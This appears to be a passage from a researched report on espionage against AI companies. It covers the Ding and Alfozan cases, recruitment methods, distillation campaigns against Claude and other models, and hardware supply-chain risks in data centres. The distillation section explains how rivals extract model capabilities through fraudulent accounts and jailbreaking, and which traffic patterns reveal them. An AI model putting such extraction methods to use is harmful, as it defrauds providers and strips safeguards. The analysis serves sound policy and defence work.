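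Google missed Ding's earlier uploads and found out partly by luck in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and then he resigned.

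Google learned only on 29 December that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China, which helped to hide his absence. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

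In January 2026 a jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government" and called his conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

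On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He wrote in his order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, that no rational jury could find it proven that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

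The dates probably explain much of this. Prosecutors relied on slides in which Ding cited Beijing's AI policies and on his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which included a promise to help China match international computing power. He wrote these in November and December 2023, months after the period the judge was considering. Ding courted officials once he had a company to promote, but he did not necessarily have them in mind when he started copying files.

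The theft convictions still stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. In August the judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, though the sanctions are not further evidence against him.

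A court has established that Ding stole trade secrets, but the accusation that he did it for Beijing failed in court. The surviving evidence suggests that he acted on his own initiative to get rich. In October, a Wall Street Journal article still described him as convicted of giving the material to China, although none of the surviving counts is for that.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, is still at an early stage. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge against him, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

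On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras had recorded Alfozan nearby on several days, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

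OpenAI then put a camera in the conference room. Prosecutors say it filmed the employee coming in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). They also say he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and had left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

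OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized board from Seeed Studio, a Chinese manufacturer. Hobbyists can buy the same board cheaply online, so the hardware and its origin are weak evidence of who was behind the recording.

In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on a detained former OpenAI engineer's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that he had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some of them. Some of the files appeared to be on the file-sharing service Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like confidential terms for a partnership between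 OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period.

Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer told the court that Alfozan has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. After a later hearing, the lawyer predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. The defence has not publicly explained the recordings in any detail and has no duty to do so before a trial.

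Officials' public claims about the Alfozan case have gone well beyond what prosecutors have told the court. When the Justice Department announced his arrest, the director of national intelligence linked it to "winning the global super intelligence race". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that about a week before the bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. By the hearing, however, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story" before him and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

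The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They cited his extensive communications with Saudi officials as a reason he might flee, and a hearing was set for 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Prosecutors had earlier said that a member of the Saudi military paid for his wife and son to fly out after the arrest. The communications and the payment are relevant to whether he would stay for his trial, which is set to start on 20 January. They are weak evidence of spying, because people have many reasons to contact their own government and governments often help citizens arrested abroad.

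If the allegations about the recordings are true, a cheap microphone recorded a month of a leading laboratory's plans without anyone accessing its computers. But that would not show whether Alfozan wanted the material for himself, a competitor or a state.

### How outsiders approach staff

OpenAI warned its staff about such risks before the arrest. In one scenario from its training sessions, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually starts asking about work. People familiar with the sessions told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also warns of offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and attempts at seduction. As an example of seduction, trainers describe a foreign service that sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a redhead, then a young man. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

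These are training stories, and the article gives no evidence that anyone has tried the playground approach on an OpenAI employee. But intelligence services do recruit in similar ways. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aviation secrets. He had used a false name to invite engineers from Western companies to give paid talks at a university in China, and then asked one of them for more sensitive information. Unlike in the Ding case, the defendant was an intelligence officer, and prosecutors had his messages to his targets.

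An approach like Xu's begins as a flattering professional invitation, which can be hard to tell apart from the real ones that AI researchers constantly get from recruiters and investors. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Outsiders can't check this figure, and most of the approaches it counts presumably went nowhere.

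North Korea's remote workers apply for jobs at companies themselves, so no existing employee has to be recruited. A worker uses a stolen or borrowed identity to get through the interviews, and the employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. An accomplice there keeps the laptop running while the worker controls it from abroad. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million.

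Even companies that take security seriously have hired applicants who lied about who they were. KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff to spot hackers, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. It discovered the deception when the engineer's new laptop started loading malware. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass interviews and then do the technical work, so a false applicant may no longer need to be a good engineer.

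These workers mostly want wages. But a worker with access to an AI company's code could take it as easily as any other employee, and the government that placed them there could ask for it. The method works better for remote or contract jobs than for jobs on a research team that meets in person every day.

### How common infiltration is

Randy Watt, whose consultancy conducts threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but he offered no count or method, and his firm makes money from concern about such threats. Aviv Nahum told the same newspaper that checking an employee's identity once misses threats that develop later, and he sells software to detect them. His argument is sound, but it is not evidence of how many employees pose such a threat.

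Watt's figure of six insiders remaining for every one caught assumes that companies catch about one in seven. Each arrest would imply one more insider at large if companies caught half of them, and 49 more if they caught one in fifty. Nobody has measured the detection rate at AI laboratories, and it is hard to see how anyone could without already knowing the number of undetected spies, which is what Watt's figure is meant to estimate.

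For the same reason, the lack of a proven state agent at a frontier laboratory is only modestly reassuring. If five agents were in place, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, there would be a 59% chance that none had been exposed. With fifty agents, there would almost certainly have been at least one public case by now, unless companies and governments kept the cases quiet. The lack of cases is therefore some evidence against very widespread infiltration, but hardly any against a handful of agents.

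The public count of cases is too low and skewed toward people who made mistakes. Ding pitched his company at a public conference while still employed by Google, and whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI left it where staff could find it. A trained agent who memorises a few good ideas would leave much less evidence. Even when someone is caught, the company may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial that would expose its secrets, and a government may prefer to keep watching the suspect.

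Other biases can make state espionage look more common than it is. Officials and newspapers publicize arrests more than acquittals, so a careless reader could count Ding and Alfozan as foreign spies, although no court has found that either is one. Many disputes over departing staff don't involve a state. For instance, xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs.

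The sample is also a poor guide to how risk varies by nationality. Trump administration officials describe the Chinese nationals at American AI companies as a security weakness, and some allege that these employees share secrets with Beijing. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme specifically to pursue Chinese economic espionage, and investigators who look mainly for links to China will find more of them than any other kind. Estimating the risk from a group of employees requires knowing what share of its members have done something wrong. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so even if a few were spies, a rule that treated all Chinese researchers as suspects would mostly affect honest ones.

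## Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can learn a lot from a model by signing up as a customer and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Because the company sells those answers, the rival doesn't need to recruit an employee or break into a server.

### How distillation works

A developer starts with its own model, called the student, which already handles language in general. The developer picks a skill the student lacks, such as fixing faulty code, and writes thousands of tasks that require it. It sends these to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answers more probable. With enough examples, the student also improves on similar tasks that were not in its training data.

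Copying a model this way can require few examples. The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

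A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so the student learns by trial and error which ones score well. The teacher's reasoning is often the most useful material, because the steps that lead to the answer to a hard problem teach much more than the answer alone.

Distillation produces a less complete copy than stealing the weights, because it transfers only the skills that the prompts drew out. The distiller also still needs a decent model, chips and engineers of its own. But the upload limits that slow the theft of weights do little to stop distillation, because a billion tokens of text take up only about 4 gigabytes and the company that runs the model sends them out on purpose. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top model, as $50 per million tokens of output, so a billion would cost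 only $50,000.

### The accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of distilling its models (Kobie, *What is AI distillation?*, 2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for only about 1% of the traffic, although the Shanghai example suggests that 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be useful.

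Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This kind of evidence is suited to identifying who was responsible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It could also see only the answers it sent, not what the laboratories did with them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports export controls on chips. In its post, it argues that distillation explains Chinese progress that others cite as proof that the controls don't work.

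On 23 April the White House adopted the companies' complaint in NSTM-4, a memo to federal agencies from its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memo described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its own rules). ASIS International reported that Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, but it described the campaigns as breaking into American networks, which distillation does not involve.

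The most detailed official accusation followed on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", and that distillation was the "critical core" of their development work.

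Two days later, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) also gives over 23 million for Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic named seven laboratories, five of which were on the agencies' list. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing its data with the authorities, so both lists may draw on the same records, which makes the overlap weaker corroboration than it seems.

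According to Exame, Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its answers. Anthropic said some of those requests contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

### Problems with the September advisory

The agencies list twelve American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later.

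Later versions explain much of this. DeepSeek kept both names for updated models. It revised V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, so it could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2. The advisory doesn't specify the versions.

The dates are harder to explain. The agencies say the distillation took place "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, and someone may have merged several campaigns into one list. The accusation may still be true, but readers can't use the list to determine which American model helped to train which Chinese one, which appears to be its purpose.

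The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use commercially, so training on its outputs is hardly malicious.

The agencies name companies, models and skills, so someone with the records could check their claims. For DeepSeek, though, they don't give the number of accounts or tokens, or explain how they know what the data was used to train. They base their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without those answers.

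The advisory's statement about what the Chinese government likely knew is weaker than it may sound. In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80%, though the advisory may be using the word more loosely. Beijing certainly knew of the allegations by September, because Anthropic had publicly accused three of the companies in February and American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. But even knowledge of the campaigns would not show that Beijing ordered or helped them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, government documents and similar records. In the official documents, it found encouragement of distillation in general but no instruction to companies to distil American models.

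The same review provides the best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Papers like this show that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, but they don't confirm the alleged covert campaigns or their size.

### Signs of a campaign and ways to resist it

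A single request in a distillation campaign usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from linked accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs from the advisory, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum use.

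Some honest customers behave like this too. A business may run automated software all night, and a university team that tests models for bias may send thousands of nearly identical questions. Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 22,800 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. A company can do better by looking at linked groups of accounts instead of single ones, but it still has to decide how to treat customers it only suspects.

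An AI company can ask its customers to prove who they are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. However, students and very small companies may have the most trouble producing the right documents.

A company can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning and show only the answer or a summary. This deprives copiers of some of the best training material, but honest users then have a harder time checking how the model reached a surprising conclusion. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic now restricts customers from editing the history of a conversation. Some developers have good reasons to edit it, such as removing a mistake or a customer's name.

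Secretly altering answers is the most troubling defence. The agencies suggest that companies vary the style and reasoning of their replies to suspected distillers, or switch those customers to a weaker model without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected would pay for the best model, get a worse one and not know to complain. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which would protect test results but wouldn't help ordinary customers, such as a law firm that relies on the answers. Adding random noise to outputs can also harm legitimate customers by making answers less accurate for everyone.

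Sharing intelligence helps because a campaign spread across several companies may look small to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing it by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But a customer could lose access to all three because of one company's mistake.

These defences seem to work at least partly. Anthropic said that Z.AI first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, found its protections too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The protections diverted the copying to a weaker model but did not stop it. Companies also have little control over answers that have already reached ordinary users. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy records of users' conversations.

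### Espionage, theft or breach of contract

Republicans on the House select committee on China want the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as "industrial espionage". The term fits poorly when someone copies a model using its ordinary answers, because a company that sells those answers is not protecting them in the usual sense. The customer hides only its identity and its purpose. The term fits better when the customer obtains reasoning that the company deliberately withholds. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that OpenAI says it disrupted such an attempt and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Even an attempt like this would be commercial rather than state espionage unless a government was behind it.

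A trade-secrets case would face several obstacles. American law expressly permits reverse engineering, and a defendant could argue that studying a product's answers is a form of it. The accuser would also have to show that its outputs produced the rival's capabilities, and Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) points out that this is hard to prove. False accounts would help the accuser, because the law prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. Prosecutors would struggle to bring people abroad to trial under computer-fraud law, according to the same Huxiu article. Copyright looks no more promising, since some legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a republished Wall Street Journal guide.

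Breach of contract is the most straightforward legal claim. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from using Claude, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Lawyers told the Journal that American companies could sue. But a laboratory that bought the outputs through an overseas middleman may never have accepted those terms, and proving the connection would be difficult. A judgment might also come several model generations too late to matter.

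The American case therefore depends mostly on deception and scale. Officials accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the false accounts, evaded restrictions and enormous volume. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a distiller has little reason to collect the original's refusals. However, Anthropic's post reports no test of the claim, and the distiller could add its own safeguards.

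China rejects the accusation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in the Chengdu talks. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

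Beijing is right that distillation is a common technique. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and few people object to distilling open-weight models. In July Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed an open letter that opposed "sweeping restrictions" on such methods but accepted targeted action against unlawful distillation. These points do not address the complaint about false accounts.

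China also says that American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models, Kobie reports. Tom's Hardware mentions that Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so this is not comparable to opening thousands of false accounts. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when it concerns the pirated books and scraped articles that American companies used to train their own models.

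Based on the public evidence, the campaigns look most like very large-scale breach of contract carried out by deception. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state directed them.

### How much it helps a follower

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some extra weight because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's design, but it would have reason to say so whether or not distillation contributed.

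Some of this disagreement may be about different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, depends much more on chips. Distillation could therefore considerably speed up a company's next update without giving it the means to build a much larger model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

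Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who blames the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, training on American models' answers had been saving Z.AI a meaningful amount of time. But this is limited evidence, because it comes from one anonymous account and "partly" could mean a lot or a little. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month.

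### Sanctions and legislation

The US government has threatened more action against covert distillation than it has taken. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. A month earlier, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) had reported that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou found no listing over distillation by mid-October. In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list, but over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

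The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. It would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions on them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Huxiu reported in July that the full House had passed it. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, so it had apparently not become law by then.

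A milder bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for stopping one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would help because any penalty has to distinguish covert extraction from routine research.

The measure most likely to hurt the accused companies soon restricts access to computing power rather than distillation. Since 19 November, some overseas data centres have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to this rented computing power entirely.

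## Equipment from rival states in data centres

When the US government limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent, it exploits China's dependence on American technology. But American data centres also depend on China for a lot of their equipment, especially for power and networking. Officials in both countries worry about what the other country's products could do once installed.

They often run together three different claims:

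- Dependence: a supplier could stop deliveries, spare parts or repairs. Sales figures can establish this, along with an estimate of how long other suppliers would need to fill the gap. The product itself may be perfectly safe.
- Vulnerability: someone could misuse a device remotely. An engineer has to demonstrate a route to the device and the harm an intruder could do from there. The manufacturer's intentions don't matter, because a criminal could use the same route.
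- Implant: someone deliberately built or altered the device to spy or sabotage. This takes a specimen that independent engineers can examine, a hidden function inside it, and grounds for ruling out innocent explanations such as a leftover test port. Blaming a government takes further evidence about who put it there.

States have used implants. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and weakened the encryption machines it sold to other governments. NSA documents published in 2014 describe staff intercepting parcels of network equipment, fitting hidden beacons and sending the parcels on to customers, which could be done without the manufacturer's knowledge. Accusations of this kind are therefore not absurd, but each needs its own evidence.

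### Server controllers and chips

A server's management controller is a small computer on the main circuit board with its own network connection. Technicians in another building can use it to restart the server, replace its firmware or install an operating system, even when the server is switched off. An intruder who controls it can do the same.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add a chip roughly the size of a grain of rice to boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people and claimed that the chip worked through the management controller and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" them, according to Quinn in *China, the FCC, and the Logic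 of Transceivers*.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. But if boards with implants had gone to almost 30 companies, someone should have been able to produce one, and in eight years nobody has done so publicly. Investigators tested samples and found nothing, though this counts for less because Supermicro hired them. The attack is technically possible, but the evidence that it happened still consists of anonymous testimony.

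The evidence that outsiders can misuse these controllers is much better. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them into some controllers without a password. The firmware came from AMI, an American company, so buying American firmware would not have helped.

AI chips have even more valuable access because they handle decrypted model weights. American data centres mostly use American-designed chips, while China relies on its rival's. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature. It published no code, circuit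 diagram or test result. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

Nvidia had a lot of Chinese revenue at stake, so its denial proves little. But Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to take apart, and the regulator would have had good reason to publish any real finding. The regulator's suspicion had some basis. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers evading export controls. The report did not suggest that the trackers could read data or that Nvidia had fitted them.

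The Chinese regulator reasoned, much as American officials do about Chinese products, that a foreign company writes the firmware, that its government wants access or control, and that the company might have to comply. This reasoning supports only a general claim that the H20 is vulnerable, and doesn't show that anyone built a backdoor into the chip.

### Optical transceivers

An optical transceiver is a small module that plugs into a network switch and converts between electrical signals and the light carried by an optical fibre. It contains a laser, a signal processor and a controller that runs firmware. In *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the US telecoms regulator, notes that manufacturers can update this firmware after installation. He argues that a compromised version could degrade or disable network links. Since a large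 training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, failing links could stall it.

Officials also fear that transceivers could steal data or install malware, but Quinn considers only disruption plausible. A transceiver converts bits to light without interpreting them, and it has little memory and no management connection to the outside world. It would have to exploit an existing bug in the software that reads the transceiver's memory to infect a switch, and nobody has documented such an attack.

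Quinn also argues, citing Microsoft, that big cloud companies encrypt data before it reaches the module. However, the encryption Microsoft describes protects traffic between its data centres. The argument is weaker inside a training cluster, where operators may leave traffic unencrypted to save time. Even there, a malicious module would have trouble recognising valuable data and finding somewhere to send it.

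Dependence is much easier to demonstrate. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers last year and took about 60% of the revenue from those used for data communications, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* gives a figure of 56%, but this is for manufacturing capacity in 2026. Zhongji Innolight alone has 27% of the data-centre market.

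The Chinese companies are also vulnerable, because they buy some of their most advanced components abroad. Quinn adds, however, that China controls some of the raw materials used to make those components. If Beijing cut off the supply of transceivers, Western governments could retaliate against the companies that make them.

### Power and cooling equipment

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that buildings and the grid use. Manufacturers and installers often connect to inverters over the internet to change settings or fix faults. An inverter normally gives no access to a model's weights, but someone who switched off many inverters at once could cut part of a data centre's power supply or disturb the local grid.

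In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, identified no manufacturer and could not determine how many devices were affected. That August the US Federal Highway Administration also warned of undocumented radios in foreign-made inverters and battery systems, so the radios probably exist.

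A hidden radio is serious because it bypasses the operator's firewall. But it might be there because the factory uses one circuit board in several products, or because the manufacturer added it for maintenance and left it out of the manual. To tell these cases from a deliberate implant, outsiders would need a model number, a teardown and a record of what the radio sent.

Equipment can be misused remotely even without a secret radio. The same Reuters report said that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. This is good evidence that someone abroad can switch off equipment its owner relies on, but not that Beijing was involved.

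Batteries power a data centre during an outage until its generators start. Compromised control electronics could disconnect the batteries at the wrong moment or disable their protection against overheating. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, so dependence on Chinese supply is well established. The public evidence for implants in batteries comes from the same reports of undocumented radios.

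Transformers are mostly copper, steel and oil, so a remote attacker can reach only the electronics attached to them, such as sensors and, on some models, the device that adjusts the voltage. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had diverted a Chinese-built transformer, intended for a substation in Colorado, to a national laboratory. The government has published no findings, so it is unclear whether the officials' suspicions were justified. Supply is the stronger concern, because a large replacement can take years to arrive. China Money Network (2026), summarising a CNBC article, lists transformers, switchgear and batteries among the Chinese products on which American AI data centres rely.

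Cooling controls operate pumps, fans and valves. If the cooling stops, a hall of AI servers may have to shut down within minutes. The attack on French supermarkets' refrigeration shows that outsiders can misuse this kind of equipment, but not that anyone built it to be misused. Many of the leading suppliers of data-centre cooling are American or European, so dependence on China is a smaller concern than unprotected remote connections.

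### Sharing a building with a rival

A data centre can contain a rival state's equipment even if its operator never buys any. In a colocation facility, several companies rent space and bring their own servers. American and Chinese companies both use data centres in South-East Asia, for example, and could easily end up in the same building.

A tenant's staff have a reason to be in the building, can watch deliveries and may meet the technicians who look after everyone's machines, though they can't automatically reach the servers in other tenants' locked cages. The tenant may also share cable ducts, power lines and a building-management network with the others. In 2018 researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed in a small test facility that one tenant could estimate the others' power use from tiny changes in voltage. This could reveal when a company starts a large training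 run, though not what the model learns.

Companies that rent parts of the same physical server are even closer, because only software and the chip's own partitions separate them. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of frontier weights by either kind of neighbour. Tenants can reduce the risk by renting a whole hall, employing their own technicians and encrypting data before it leaves their cage. WilmerHale advises operators to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and how they will use the computing power. These checks are harder when a tenant rents through a shell company.

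### The American restrictions

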